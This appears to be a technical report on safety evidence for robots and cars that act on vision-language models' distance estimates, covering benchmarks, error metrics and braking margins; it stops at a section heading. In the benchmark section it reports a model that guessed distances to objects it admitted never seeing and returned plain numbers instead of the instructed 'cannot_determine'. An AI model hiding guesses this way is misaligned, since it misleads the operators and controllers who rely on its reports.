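# Safety requirements for robots and vehicles that act on a vision-language model's distance estimates

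## How does a model's statement about distance come to move a machine?

A vision-language model (VLM) is a neural network that takes images and text as input and answers in text. Given a photograph of a warehouse aisle and asked how far away the nearest person is, it can answer in metres. Such an answer is a metric estimate, meaning a statement of distance, size or position in physical units. VLMs were first used to caption pictures and answer questions about them, and a wrong distance did little damage there. Engineers have since connected them to drones, legged robots, robot arms and vehicles, where a wrong distance can cause a collision. The safety evidence a manufacturer should provide before a machine may act on such an estimate depends heavily on how the model produces the number and what comes between it and the motors.

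### How the number arises

*Unlocking Dense Metric Depth Estimation in VLMs* (Yu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) describes the three parts of a standard VLM. A vision encoder turns the image into a series of tokens, each a list of numbers. A projector converts these into a form the language model can take in. The language model then generates text from the image tokens and the user's question. It produces this text one token at a time. A text token is a word, part of a word or often a single digit, so "2.6" comes out as a "2", then a point, then a "6". At each step, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. *Visual hallucination detection in large vision-language models via evidential conflict* (2025) describes the model as adding the most probable token to the text and then running again.

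Many systems instead pick tokens with some randomness, so the same picture can yield 2.6 m on one call and 2.4 m on the next. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs as Generalist Vision-Language-Action Agents for Drone Control* (Park, Lee et al., 2026) put ten models in sole charge of drones and ran nine of them with moderate randomness. In its documentation for *Gemini Robotics ER*, a family of VLMs for robots, Google advises developers to ask several times and average the results when precision matters. Averaging reduces the scatter but not any error that all the answers share.

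Ordinary training does little to teach the network that 2.6 is close to 2.7. It penalises departures from the correct text, and Zuo, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Numerical Prediction in LLMs via Smooth MMD Alignment*, point out that the penalty ignores numerical distance: when the correct digit is "3", predicting "4" is penalised as heavily as predicting "7". They tested arithmetic, clock faces and charts, not distances in a scene, but the model produces digits by the same process in each case. *Decoding-based Regression* (2025) argues that training with this same penalty is still a valid way for a network to learn to predict quantities token by token, but it does not cover outputs that mix the number with other words, such as "person about 2.6 m away".

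Early VLMs had also seen few distances in training. *SpatialVLM* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2024) was an early attempt to supply them. It generated two billion questions and answers, half of them quantitative, from ten million images. The distances came from a depth-estimation network rather than physical measurement, and the program that generated the answers rounded them as a person might. The number of decimal places in a VLM's answer may therefore reflect the style of its training text more than the precision of the estimate.

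A single photograph also does not determine the scale of the scene. A distant person seen through a narrow-angle lens can look as large as a nearby person seen through a wide-angle one. Park and colleagues used a simulated camera with a 90° field of view and a real drone whose camera covers 56.4°. Their conversion formula places an object that looks the same size in both images almost twice as far from the real drone as from the simulated camera.

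### Sensors that measure, networks that infer

Lidar sends out a laser pulse and times the echo. The distance is half the travel time multiplied by the speed of light, so a pulse reflected by a person 2.6 m away returns after about 17 billionths of a second. A stereo camera compares two views of the same scene. This is a form of triangulation across calibrated views, which *Foundation Models for Autonomous Driving Perception* (Sathyam and Li, 2025) describes as the traditional way to recover three-dimensional structure. If the lenses sit a distance B apart and have focal length f in pixels, an object that shifts by s pixels between the views lies at a depth of f × B / s. With lenses 12 cm apart and a focal length of 800 pixels, a person at 2.6 m shifts by about 37 pixels and a van at 30 m by only 3.2. A one-pixel error changes the person's estimated depth by about 7 cm, but it can put the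 van as near as 23 m or as far as 44 m.

Dedicated depth networks work from one image, as a VLM can, and infer distance from appearance. They output a depth for every pixel, and their training penalty typically grows with the size of the error. Yu and colleagues' penalty depends on the logarithm of the ratio between predicted and true depth. The same team attached this kind of depth output to a VLM, so the distinction between the two types of model is becoming less clear, but an ordinary VLM still outputs only text.

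Lidar, stereo cameras and VLMs can all give wrong distances. An engineer can trace a lidar reading to a time, or a stereo reading to a shift in pixels, and test how well the device measures it. An engineer can't test a VLM's estimate, such as "2.6", in this way because it isn't calculated from a measured quantity.

### Two invented machines

From here on, this report uses two invented examples. In the first, a wheeled robot carries bins along a warehouse aisle that it shares with workers. A program regularly sends the forward camera's image to a VLM, which returns "person about 2.6 m away". In the second, a VLM receives an image from the front camera of a car driving along a street and outputs "stopped van 30 m ahead".

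In both cases, the dangerous mistake is usually an overestimate. The person may actually be 1.8 m away, for example, or the van 22 m. An underestimate mostly causes delay, although a car that brakes hard for a van much farther away than estimated may surprise the driver behind.

### From the statement to the motors

The most direct method is to pass the number to a controller, a conventional program that turns targets into motor commands. In the drone benchmark of Park and colleagues, the model returns a point in the image and a distance in metres. The point fixes a ray from the camera, and the distance sets how far along that ray the drone should go, so a wrong distance changes the length of the move but not the heading. The outdoor controller caps each step at 3 m, so a model that puts a car at 40 m when it is 20 m away does no harm in that step. When the model's estimate is below 5 m,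 the controller scales the step by 0.6, and when it is below 2 m, the controller brakes. If the model places a target at 2.1 m when it is 1.9 m away, the drone moves forward again instead of stopping, so this 20 cm error matters more than the earlier 20 m one. The estimate can also be out of date by the time the drone acts on it, because the median delay per step ranged from 0.6 to 3.5 seconds across the ten models, and a person who is walking will have moved in that time.

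Other controllers convert distance into time. *See, Point, Fly* (2025), another drone system, divides the distance to travel by a preset speed to find how long to fly. *NaVILA* (Cheng, Kautz and colleagues, 2024) uses a model to write instructions such as "moving forward 75cm" for a four-legged robot. A small text-matching program extracts the number, and the robot walks at 0.5 m/s for the time needed to cover that distance, here 1.5 seconds. If the model's estimate is double the correct distance, the robot is told to walk twice as far as it should. The robot has some protection because a separate learned controller moves its legs and uses lidar to avoid obstacles, including glass.

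Some systems use a category instead of a number. A prompt in *HomeSafe-Bench* (2026), a test of whether VLMs notice unsafe actions by household robots, defines "close" as within 50 cm. *VLN-Pilot* (2026) has the model choose a drone's next state from a fixed set, such as searching for an object or passing through a door, and the controller then runs preset motions of fixed length. Categories are easier to check than numbers, and small errors don't matter unless the true distance is near the boundary, where they can change the machine's whole response. If the warehouse robot's model returns "not near" for a person who is near, the controller cannot determine whether the error was five centimetres or five metres, and it has no figure to compare with another sensor's.

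A point or box in an image doesn't include distance, so something else must supply the depth. Google's robot models return points as a vertical and a horizontal coordinate, each scaled from 0 to 1000, which a developer can pass straight to a robot's control software. In *VLN on the Fly* (2026), a small VLM on board a drone names one of nine regions of the picture or reports that the target is not visible. The program takes the median of the measured depths in that region, and a supervising program checks the resulting goal before the drone flies to it. The typical error with this method is to measure the distance to the wrong object accurately. The median follows the majority of pixels, so if a worker fills a third of the region and a wall fills the rest, the program gets the distance to the wall. Swapped coordinates cause a similar error, since some models give the horizontal value first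 and others the vertical. Park and colleagues therefore set their software to match each model's coordinate order.

With tool calls, the model's output names a function, and an ordinary program runs it. Google's *Task orchestration* guide gives the model two functions for a simulated arm, one to move to a position and one to open or close the gripper. The program runs whatever function the model calls, returns the result and prompts the model for the next step, for at most fifteen rounds. A developer could add a function that stops the robot. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) reports a model halting a humanoid when a person was nearby. A needless stop wastes time, but a missed one is worse, because the absence of a call looks the same whether the aisle is empty or the model has failed to detect a person.

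A model can also fail to make a call for reasons unrelated to what it sees. In Park and colleagues' drone tests, models had to declare arrival with an explicit "finished" action. Qwen3.5-9B, a mid-sized model, came within the required radius in 63% of its runs but succeeded in only 21%, because it so often failed to declare arrival. Models that scored higher on a test of following standing instructions were also more reliable at declaring arrival once they reached the target. Declaring arrival at a car is a different task from stopping for a person, but a stop function also depends on the model making a call in response to what it sees.

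The tool may also be a measuring instrument. In *Seeing Is Not Measuring* (2026), the VLM calls one program to detect objects in three dimensions, another to place the detections in one coordinate frame, and a third to compute the distance between surfaces. *SpaceMCP* (2026) takes a similar approach and reports its largest gains where the interface returns the metric quantity directly. The model can still choose the wrong object, in which case the tools compute a distance that is irrelevant to the danger.

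A vision-language-action model (VLA) converts images and an instruction directly into motor control (Parada, *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, 2026), so nobody sees a distance estimate. The output may be joint positions for an arm, or velocities, waypoints or thrust for a drone, according to the review *Vision Language Action (VLA) Models for Unmanned Aerial Robotics and Bimanual Manipulation* (2026). In *DA-Nav* (2026), a city navigation system, the model predicts a row of waypoints, and the controller steers for the farthest one and slows down in sharp turns. If a car of this kind misjudges the distance to the van, the error shows only as a path that runs too far forward.

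Errors in the spatial judgement of a vision-language-action (VLA) model are hard to find because a tester has to infer that judgement from what the machine does, whereas a stated distance such as "30 m" can be checked with a tape measure. *Spa-Bench* (2026) tests spatial judgement with real robots at a table. It keeps the scene and the required motion the same but replaces a direct instruction with one that requires the robot to work out, for example, which object is larger or third in a row. None of its six tasks requires a distance in metres.

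### What rests on the estimate

The effect of a distance statement depends on how it is used. When it serves as advice, a person decides how to act on it. *WalkGPT* (2026), a VLM for pedestrian navigation, includes distances to objects in its text, and the walker decides how to move. The warehouse robot's "2.6 m" would also be advice if it appeared on a remote supervisor's screen. How much protection the supervisor adds depends on whether they can also see the aisle and have time to look.

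As an input to planning, the estimate helps the machine choose a route or speed, while an independent system prevents collisions. The warehouse robot might use the 2.6 m estimate to decide which side to pass the worker on, while a laser scanner stops the robot if anything comes too close. A bad estimate then leads to a clumsy detour or an abrupt stop.

If the scanner is absent, or covers only part of the robot's path, the estimate becomes part of a safety function, which is a function whose failure can directly raise the risk of injury. Stopping when a person is near is one example. That function includes everything needed to stop the robot: the camera, the model, the program that compares 2.6 m with a limit, and the brakes. The estimate's role depends on the rest of the machine and can't be inferred from the model's wording. If a manufacturer removes the scanner to save money, the VLM moves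 from a planning role to a safety role even though its code hasn't changed. Google tells users of its robot models that they are responsible for keeping the surroundings safe, which leaves the company that builds the machine to work out which role the estimate has.

In safety engineering, a hazard is a potential source of harm, such as a loaded robot moving in an aisle where people walk or a car closing on a stopped van. Risk combines the likelihood of that harm with its severity. How much a wrong distance estimate raises the risk depends on what the machine is doing. An 80 cm overestimate adds no risk while a robot stands at its charger, but it adds a great deal when the robot is moving towards a person. The average error over all the pictures in a test therefore cannot show whether a machine is safe.

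The operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions under which the maker intends the system to work. The robot's ODD might cover operation indoors, on level floors, in lit aisles, below a certain speed, and among adults who stand or walk. The maker may have left out conditions the robot will meet, such as a worker kneeling behind a pallet to pick up a dropped box, and the model's distance estimates may not be reliable under all the conditions listed.

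A safety case is a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. For the hypothetical robot, the top claim might be that it will not hit workers fast enough to injure them. Supporting claims would cover the brakes, the delay between picture and command, and the size and frequency of distance overestimates within the ODD, each backed by tests or analysis. The safety case depends mostly on the scanner if the VLM's estimate is only used to steer detours, but if the estimate triggers the stop, the maker has to justify relying on it.

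## How accurate are the estimates, and do they depend on the image?

To justify a stop that relies on a VLM, the maker of the warehouse robot needs to know how often an estimate like "2.6 m" is wrong and by how much. In some published tests, the best models get most distances nearly right, while in others the answers hardly change when testers remove the image. Most of this disagreement comes from differences between models and between indoor and outdoor scenes. Some comes from the scoring method, since common methods can rank a dangerous model above a harmless one.

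### Scoring a distance

Mean absolute error is the average of |ŷ − y| in metres, where y is the true distance and ŷ is the model's estimate. Relative error divides each error by the true distance, giving |ŷ − y| / y. When the robot's model estimates 2.6 m for a person at 1.8 m, the error is 0.8 m, or 44%. When the car's model estimates 30 m for a van at 22 m, the error is 8 m, or 36%. The car's error is ten times as large in metres but smaller as a percentage, so an average in metres over both kinds of scene would depend mostly on the car's errors.

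Many recent benchmarks use mean relative accuracy (MRA), the score of VSI-Bench, a 2025 test with videos of indoor scenes. It compares the relative error with ten tolerances, from 50% down to 5%, and awards a tenth of a point for each one the answer meets:

MRA = (1/10) × Σ 1[ |ŷ − y| / y < 1 − θ ], for θ = 0.50, 0.55, …, 0.95

The term 1[…] equals 1 when the condition in the brackets holds and 0 when it doesn't, and 1 − θ is the tolerance. The robot's 44% error is within only the 50% and 45% tolerances, so it scores 0.2. The car's 36% error is also within the 40% tolerance, so it scores 0.3. A benchmark score is the average over all questions, often given as a percentage.

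Suppose three models estimate the distance to a person who stands 2.5 m from the camera in each of ten pictures. Model A's estimate is always 2.2 m, and model B's is always 2.8 m. Model C's estimate is exactly right in nine pictures and 5.5 m in the tenth.

| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute error | 0.30 m | 0.30 m | 0.30 m |
| Mean relative error | 12% | 12% | 12% |
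| MRA | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Root-mean-square error | 0.30 m | 0.30 m | 0.95 m |
| Answers within 25% of the truth | 100% | 100% | 90% |

All three models have the same mean absolute error and mean relative error, but a robot using model A would stop a little early, one using model B would stop a little late, and one using model C would once act as if the person were more than twice as far away as they are. Model C still gets the best MRA, because an answer that is 50% off already scores zero and a 120% miss doesn't lower the score any further. Root-mean-square error gives large misses more weight because it squares each miss before averaging, then takes the square root. It is the only score here on which model C looks much worse than the others.

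For errors of this size, none of these scores depends on whether the estimate was too long or too short, so none of the five rows distinguishes model A from model B. To find the direction of the errors, a tester has to keep the sign of each one or look at the ratio of estimated to true distance. MRA also depends on the mix of distances in the test. A 10 cm error is 20% of a 0.5 m gap but 2% of a 5 m gap, so a model that makes the same errors in centimetres gets a lower MRA in a small bathroom than in a hall.

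### Distances inside scanned rooms

*Seeking in Space* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 VLMs in November 2026 on ActSpace-Bench, which has 994 questions about 72 real indoor scenes. The true answers came from laser or depth-camera scans of the same rooms. A model starts with one photograph and explores by selecting neighbouring ones, each about 0.3 m or a 45° turn away. Software reports how far it has moved. It keeps only the starting photograph and the eight most recent ones in view, and after at most 40 steps it answers several questions together. Of these questions, 248 ask for the distance in metres between the centres of two objects, such as a washing machine and a stool. The others ask which object is nearer or in which direction something lies. The main results cover 962 questions, because the evidence for the other 32 was more than 40 steps away.

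A wrong answer in such a test can mean that the model misjudged what it saw or never looked in the right place. To separate the two causes, the team also showed each model the photographs along the shortest route that reveals everything needed to answer the questions. On this route, 84% of Claude Opus 5.5's distance estimates and 89% of GPT-6.1 Sol's fell within 25% of the true distance. When the models explored for themselves, the share was about 70%.

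The estimates were usually too short. The median ratio of estimated to true distance was below one for 20 of the 23 models, and it was about 0.95 for Opus and Sol with or without the ideal route. Liu and colleagues conclude that the bias comes from misjudging scale rather than from missing views.

For collision avoidance, underestimating a distance is usually safer than overestimating it. But a model with a median of 0.95 can still seriously overestimate one distance in ten. On the ideal route, 16% of Opus's distances and 11% of Sol's were more than a quarter too short or too long. Multiplying every answer by 1.05 to correct the bias would also be unwise, because it would bring the median up to the true distance and make about half of the answers too long.

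If the robot's model reports 2.6 m and is within 25% of the true distance, the person could be anywhere from 2.1 m to 3.5 m away. The invented overestimate, in which the person is 1.8 m away, falls outside that range. The 248 distance questions are far too few to measure how often very large errors occur.

People also have difficulty estimating distances in metres. Expert annotators who answered a subset of the questions from well-chosen photographs scored 98% on which object is nearer but only 65% MRA on distances. Opus and Sol scored 54% and 53% on distances while exploring, and random guessing scored 17%. The human score isn't directly comparable because the annotators didn't have to find the evidence themselves.

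These are distances between objects in static rooms, but the robot needs the gap between its own front edge and the nearest part of a person who may be walking. The definition of distance matters even in a static room. In *Seeing Is Not Measuring*, distances between the centres of objects, computed from their true outlines, differed by 0.64 m on average from a benchmark's answers, which were measured from surface to surface. A worker's outstretched hand can be that much closer to the robot than the middle of the worker's body.

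A smaller experiment by Liu and colleagues comes closer to the robot's task. At the end of each exploration, they asked two models, GPT-6.1 Terra and Claude Haiku 5.5, to place the objects relative to the camera's starting position. For objects in photographs still in view, the median error was 0.42 m for Terra and 0.50 m for Haiku. Once those photographs were no longer in view, the models often gave no position, and when they did, the median error was 1.4 m for Terra and 2.1 m for Haiku. Designers should expect the larger errors when a robot uses a model to locate a person who has just left the picture, even if the person has not moved since.

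### Answers about things the model never saw

A model that can't tell how far away something is should decline to answer, and ActSpace-Bench also tests whether models do this. Liu and colleagues made 64 questions unanswerable by removing every photograph of the object in question, and the main results include 63 of them. They instructed the models to reply "cannot_determine" whenever the available information wasn't enough to answer a question.

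| Model | Overall score when exploring | Answerable questions attempted | Unanswerable questions declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 74.0% | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 68.7% | 87.4% | 33.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 61.2% | 95.3% | 15.9% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 55.1% | 60.8% | 84.1% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 45.2% | 79.2% | 50.3% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 40.3% | 72.4% | 44.4% |

Opus, the model with the highest score, never declined to answer. In 37.4% of its episodes, it wrote that it had never seen an object and then answered anyway. One of its notes reads "table never seen, so Q2 and Q3 are guesses". These notes go into a separate, optional field of the reply, so a controller that reads only the answer field would receive an ordinary number such as "2.4", with no sign that the model had guessed.

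The scoring partly explains this behaviour. Declining an answerable question earns nothing and a guess sometimes earns something, so guessing raises the total. However, the instructions didn't explain how refusals would be scored, and they specified "cannot_determine" for exactly this situation. Opus did little better on the ideal route, where it had seen everything except the removed objects. It declined 9 of the 63 unanswerable questions there.

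A model can refuse often without knowing what it has missed, so Liu and colleagues compared how often each model declined answerable questions when the evidence was in view and when the model had never found it. Terra came closest to declining only when it lacked evidence. Sol, Luna and Haiku declined just 32 to 42% of the questions whose evidence they had never found, and Opus and Sonnet declined almost none. GLM-4.6V, a smaller open model, declined about 30% in both situations, so its refusals didn't indicate whether it had found the evidence. Two other small models declined more often when they could see the objects than when they couldn't.

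When Haiku had only the starting photograph, however, it attempted only 6.8% of the answerable questions and declined the rest. Seeing much of a room seems to make this model more willing to guess about the parts it missed. A robot's camera nearly always provides that kind of partial view, because pallets and shelving hide some of the aisle.

Terra was right on 87% of the questions it attempted, compared with 79% for Opus, but it left 39% of the answerable questions unanswered. Many of those were about objects whose photographs were no longer in view, a type of question Terra declined 71% of the time. If the warehouse robot stopped every time Terra declined to answer, it would be safe but would stop often.

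### The same answer from every side

One way to check a distance estimate is to ask the model again from another angle. For example, a robot's camera might move half a metre sideways, and the model might still put a shelf 3 m from a pillar. *Consistent Yet Wrong* (Bhat and Yamasaki, June 2026) used a set of questions named ViewDiag to test whether such agreement means the estimate is correct.

The test used 176 pairs of objects in 80 scenes, with between two and ten views of each pair, for 1,308 queries in all. Most scenes were computer-generated interiors, some were real rooms, and 295 of the queries used street scenes recorded from a car. In each query, the model had to estimate the distance in metres between two marked regions. The distance between two fixed objects stays the same when the camera moves, so a model that measures well should give the same correct answer for every view, but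 the tested VLMs often gave the same wrong answer instead.

Many of the models repeated a very small set of numbers. Qwen2-VL-7B, a 2024 model with seven billion parameters, gave its most common answer to 40% of all queries, and LLaVA-1.6 gave its most common answer to 56%. Bhat and Yamasaki summarise this repetition with a measure they call effective support, 1 / Σp², where p is the share of queries that received a particular answer. A model that used ten numbers equally often would have an effective support of 10. Qwen2-VL-7B had an effective support of 7.2, although the test contains 176 pairs.

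The comparison model, ZoeDepth, is a dedicated depth network with no language model. Its effective support was about 450. A perfect model would give at most 176 different answers, one per pair, so ZoeDepth's answers must have shifted between views of the same pair. It was still more accurate than the VLMs, with a mean absolute error of 4.6 m, compared with 6.2 m for InternVL3-8B, the best general-purpose VLM in the test, and 6.4 m for Qwen2-VL-7B. DepthLM, a VLM adapted for depth estimation, had an error of 5.8 m.

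The errors were much larger outdoors. Qwen2-VL-7B missed by 1.0 m on average in the real rooms and by 16.6 m in the street scenes. A model with constant relative error would also miss by more metres outdoors, where distances are longer, but this can't fully explain the increase, since ZoeDepth missed by only 8.1 m on average in the same street scenes. Bhat and Yamasaki tried correcting each model by multiplying all its answers by the constant that suited it best. This reduced the worst VLM's error from 15.1 m to 6.8 m, but the errors of the better ones hardly changed, and some rose slightly.

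Agreement between views is weak evidence of accuracy, because a model that answers "2 metres" whenever a picture contains furniture gives the same number from every side, just as a model that measures the scene correctly does. The sum Σp² is also the chance that two randomly chosen answers are the same. For Qwen2-VL-7B it is about 14%, even though two such answers will nearly always be about different objects. Repeated calls on one picture are even weaker evidence, because the picture and the model's biases stay the same. Averaging the answers, as Google advises, therefore doesn't remove an error caused by those biases.

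The two researchers also compared the internal activity of three of the models on pairs of views that had produced the same answer. The activity changed with the view in Qwen2-VL-7B and DepthLM, but stayed almost the same in SpatialRGPT, a VLM specially trained on spatial questions. Changing activity with an unchanged answer is a sign of trouble only when the errors are also large, because a model that measured correctly would also give the same answer from different views.

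A more informative check is to change the true distance and see whether the estimate changes with it. ViewDiag didn't do this, but a robot can do it whenever it moves. If its wheel sensors show that it has moved one metre towards a worker who is standing still, an estimate that began at 2.6 m should now be near 1.6 m. A model that still answers 2.6 m fails the check, even though its answers are perfectly consistent with each other.

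### Taking the picture away

Testers can also remove the image. If a model still scores well, it must be relying on what rooms and objects are usually like. Sofas and televisions, for example, tend to stand two or three metres apart, and a model can learn that from text.

*Seeing Is Not Measuring* asked Qwen3.5-4B, a small 2026 model, 401 indoor distance questions with and without the images. Its mean relative accuracy was 0.46 with the images and 0.29 without them, so guesses about typical rooms could account for well over half of the score. Letting the model call measurement programs raised its score to 0.74. *ReVSI* (2026) replaced every video frame with a black image and asked for the sizes of objects. Several models still had surprisingly high scores, though a model that depends on its input should fail completely on this test.

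*ReVSI* also found faults in VSI-Bench, the test that many developers had used to show progress. Some of its "true" sizes came from patchy scans and implied doors and windows of impossible height. Always answering "2" would have scored 62% on the counting questions. Most of the distance questions had answers below 2 m, which makes typical values easy to guess. The rebuilt benchmark drops the shortest distances and includes more objects of unusual size. The warehouse robot needs the same kind of test, because a model that has learned typical spacings will do worst when a person stands somewhere unusual, such as between two pallets that normally touch.

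A model can also give a wrong answer with high confidence while ignoring the picture. *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026) shows examples from general visual questions in which three small or older models said visible objects were absent or named the wrong colours. The models assigned these answers a probability above 99%, and the answers didn't change when the researchers removed the relevant part of the picture. None of the examples involves distances, but they are a reason not to treat a high token probability as proof that a model used the picture, and there are better ways to state uncertainty.

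### Depth from the camera, and distances outdoors

Most of the results so far concern the gap between two objects, which is harder to judge than the distance from the camera to one object. *Metric-Bench* (Xi, Zhang and colleagues, September 2026) tested both, with 1,340 questions about 134 photographs of real rooms. Each question gives the true measurements of some objects and asks for a measurement of another. A typical question gives the length of one object and the height of a second, and asks for the length of a third. In principle, the model can use the given measurements to work out the scale of the scene, which a single photograph doesn't otherwise fix.

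The team tested 15 VLMs and also gave people a sample of 400 questions. People reached an average MRA of 77%, and 79% of their answers were within a factor of 1.25 of the truth (between 20% too short and 25% too long). On the same sample, GPT-5-mini had an MRA of 38%, and 40% of its answers were within that range. Its root-mean-square error was 0.78 m, compared with 0.27 m for people. On the full set of questions, the best publicly available model, a version of VST-7B trained for spatial tasks, had an MRA of 40%.

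The average combines very different scores for different kinds of question. On depth, meaning an object's distance from the camera, GPT-5-mini scored 59% and Gemini-2.5-Flash 62%. On distances between objects, they scored 23% and 19%. The robot's "person about 2.6 m away" is a depth estimate, so tests of distances between objects may understate how well VLMs would do in the aisle. People scored 76% on depth, still well above both models. Both models are small or fast versions from 2025, and the strongest current ones would probably do better.

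Known sizes helped surprisingly little. Xi and colleagues trained their own model, MetricReasoner, to reason from the reference objects, which raised the average MRA to 49%. When they varied the number of references, the model scored 47.6% with none, 48.6% with four, and 46.9% with five. A surveyor could use one known length in a photograph to fix the scale of nearby objects, so a gain of one point from four references suggests that the model makes little use of them. Writing the height of the shelving into the prompt therefore probably won't solve the robot's scale problem. The training also didn't improve estimates of distances between objects, where MetricReasoner scored 20%, slightly below the model it started from.

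There is less evidence from outdoors, and it is older. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *From Indoor to Open World*, pushed a cart with stereo cameras and lidar through parks, campuses and plazas, and used the measurements to check answers about the videos. On a small sample of distance questions, Gemini-2.5-Pro had an MRA of 34%, GPT-5 had 25%, and people had only 39%. Gemini came close to human performance, but a human guess in metres is a poor standard for a machine, because drivers don't usually estimate the gap to a van in metres before braking. Wu and colleagues also found that models with large gains on indoor tests had improved very little outdoors.

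Training on driving scenes reduces the error. *Qwen-Drive-1.0* (2026) reports a root-mean-square error of 7.78 m on Ego3D-Bench for a VLM built for autonomous driving, about 41% lower than before. Ego3D-Bench comes from *Spatial Reasoning with Vision-Language Models in Ego-Centric Multi-View Scenes* (2025) and uses pictures from several cameras on a car. The remaining error is about as large as the one in the invented example, where the model puts a van at 30 m when it is 22 m away.

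*Qwen-Drive-1.0* suggests that the improvement comes from the model learning to use things of fairly constant size and spacing, such as parked cars, dashed lane markings and streetlights, rather than from precise internal geometry. If so, the estimate depends on the image, but through an assumption about how the street is laid out. The model could misjudge the distance to the van on a road with unusually long lane markings, or at night when none are visible, and it would have no separate measurement to reveal the mistake.

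### Seeing the object at all

A model has to detect an object before it can estimate the distance to it, so an average error over stated distances leaves out every object the model missed. *Evaluating Small Vision-Language Models on Distance-Dependent Traffic Perception* (Theodoridis, Brophy and colleagues, October 2025) tests this earlier step with simple questions about objects at known distances from 5 to 50 m, such as whether a pedestrian is crossing, which way a person is walking or what colour a traffic light is. The models don't have to estimate any distances. The test has 9,368 questions about simulated scenes and 9,781 about real ones.

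The study tested nine VLMs with fewer than four billion parameters, because a vehicle's computer has limited memory. The best model answered about 59% of questions correctly, compared with 37% for random choice. Twenty-three volunteers, who answered 62 questions each, got 85% right. Most models' accuracy fell almost steadily with distance on several kinds of question, including whether people were present and how many there were. The volunteers also did worse on some of these questions at long range, but they were still much more accurate than the models. Every model did about as well as random guessing when asked which way a person in a real street was walking, even at 5 m.

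When the models made errors about pedestrians, they mostly missed people who were there. In simulated scenes with nobody crossing, they were almost always right, but when someone was crossing far away, they tended to answer "No". Theodoridis and colleagues find the low rate of false alarms encouraging, and it does help a car avoid braking needlessly. Missing a pedestrian is more dangerous, though, and it leaves the car with no distance estimate to check against a second sensor. Qwen2.5-VL-3B answered "No" to nearly every question about crossing pedestrians, yet it was the best of the small models at counting them in the simulated scenes.

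The wording of the question also affected accuracy. When the testers rephrased a question about whether any pedestrians were crossing to begin with "Do you see" and added the word "currently", the accuracy of one model, DeepSeek-VL2-Tiny, fell by 33 percentage points. Most changes were far smaller, averaging between 2 and 5 points depending on the model. Even so, test results are specific to the prompt as well as the model, and a developer who rewords the robot's prompt after testing may change its accuracy.

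### Which findings apply to the strongest models

The strongest current models use the picture, at least indoors. In one condition of ActSpace-Bench, the model receives only the questions and must guess. Across all question types, Opus scored 44% without pictures and 86% on the ideal route, and Sol went from 42% to 90%. Qwen3.8-27B, a mid-sized open model, improved from 42% to 73%. Pictures did not help InternVL3.5-8B, which scored 36% without them and 35% with them. None of the models with special spatial training gained more than one point. *ReVSI* found a similar division when it corrected the faulty questions. Proprietary models kept their scores or improved, while open models lost up to 40% on some tasks.

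Bhat and Yamasaki's finding that answers stay fixed and wrong therefore applies to small and older models, and may not hold for Opus 5.5 or GPT-6.1 Sol. But agreement across viewpoints doesn't prove any model's answer correct, as they point out, because even a strong model can repeat the same error from each viewpoint. Opus, the best explorer in ActSpace-Bench, also has an extreme tendency to guess about unseen objects, so that problem isn't limited to weak models. It is much less clear how well the strongest models judge distances in traffic, because the outdoor results come from 2025 models or specialised ones.

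A robot or vehicle may not run one of the strongest models. Theodoridis and colleagues note that InternVL3-78B, the large model they used for comparison, needs about 156 GB of memory for its parameters alone, while a common computer for self-driving cars had 64 GB in total. A maker can run a large model in a data centre and accept the delay and the risk of a lost connection, or put a small model on board. If the robot carries a four-billion-parameter model, the 84% and 89% from ActSpace-Bench don't show how accurate its "2.6 m" is, so the maker has to measure that model's errors with the robot's own camera and prompt, in the aisles where it will work.

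## How much error can a physical action tolerate?

A 25% error in a distance estimate can be harmless or fatal, depending on what the machine does with the estimate. Before testing any model, a maker can calculate the permitted error from the machine's speed, its reaction time and how hard it can brake.

### Stopping for the van

A car that has to stop for a stationary obstacle needs a distance of

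S = v·t + v² / (2a)

Here v is the speed, t is the delay between image capture and the brakes taking hold, and a is the deceleration. At 50 km/h (13.9 m/s), with a 0.5 s delay and firm braking at 6 m/s², the car travels 6.9 m before the brakes act and 16.1 m while braking, about 23 m in all.

Suppose the controller brakes hard as soon as the model reports a van at 30 m or less. If the 30 m estimate is exact, the car stops in 23 m, with 7 m to spare. If the estimate is 25% too long, the van is really 24 m away and the car stops 1 m short of it. In the invented case, the van is 22 m away and the car hits it at about 13 km/h. The largest overestimate the car can tolerate is 30/23 − 1, or about 30%.

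Delay uses up the same margin:

| Delay before braking | Stopping distance from 50 km/h | Largest tolerable overestimate at a stated 30 m |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 s | 18.9 m | 59% |
| 0.5 s | 23.0 m | 30% |
| 0.8 s | 27.2 m | 10% |
| 1.0 s | 30.0 m | 0% |
| 1.5 s | 36.9 m | none: the car hits the van even if the estimate is exact |

In the last row, the car is still travelling at about 33 km/h when it reaches the van, so one extra second of delay does more damage than the 8 m overestimate in the invented case.

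The tolerance also depends on the road surface and the speed. On a wet surface that limits braking to 4 m/s², the car needs 31 m to stop even with the half-second delay, so even an accurate estimate of 30 m comes too late. At 30 km/h on a dry road, it needs 10 m to stop, so the model could report three times the true distance without causing a crash.

A VLM is poorly suited to making this calculation. In *Dynamics-Informed Vision–Language Models*, Schäfer and Betz argue that models working mainly from images and text struggle with braking distance because they don't account for the machine's own speed and physical limits. They propose building that information into the model. For a maker who needs safety evidence now, it is simpler to have the model report the distance and let an ordinary program use that distance and the machine's speed to decide whether to brake.

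In *Monitoring Safety Properties for Autonomous Driving Systems with Vision-Language Models*, Toledo, Elbaum and colleagues used a VLM to sort vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians into distance bands ending at 25, 40 and 60 m, which they matched to safe braking distances at 25, 35 and 45 mph. A program then checked recorded drives for moments when something was inside the band for the car's speed and the car failed to brake. It found 27 of 34 such violations. One of the seven misses came from an error of perhaps a metre or two. The car was doing 43 mph and the vehicle ahead was just under 40 m away, but the model put it in the 40–60 m band.

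### Keeping clear of a person

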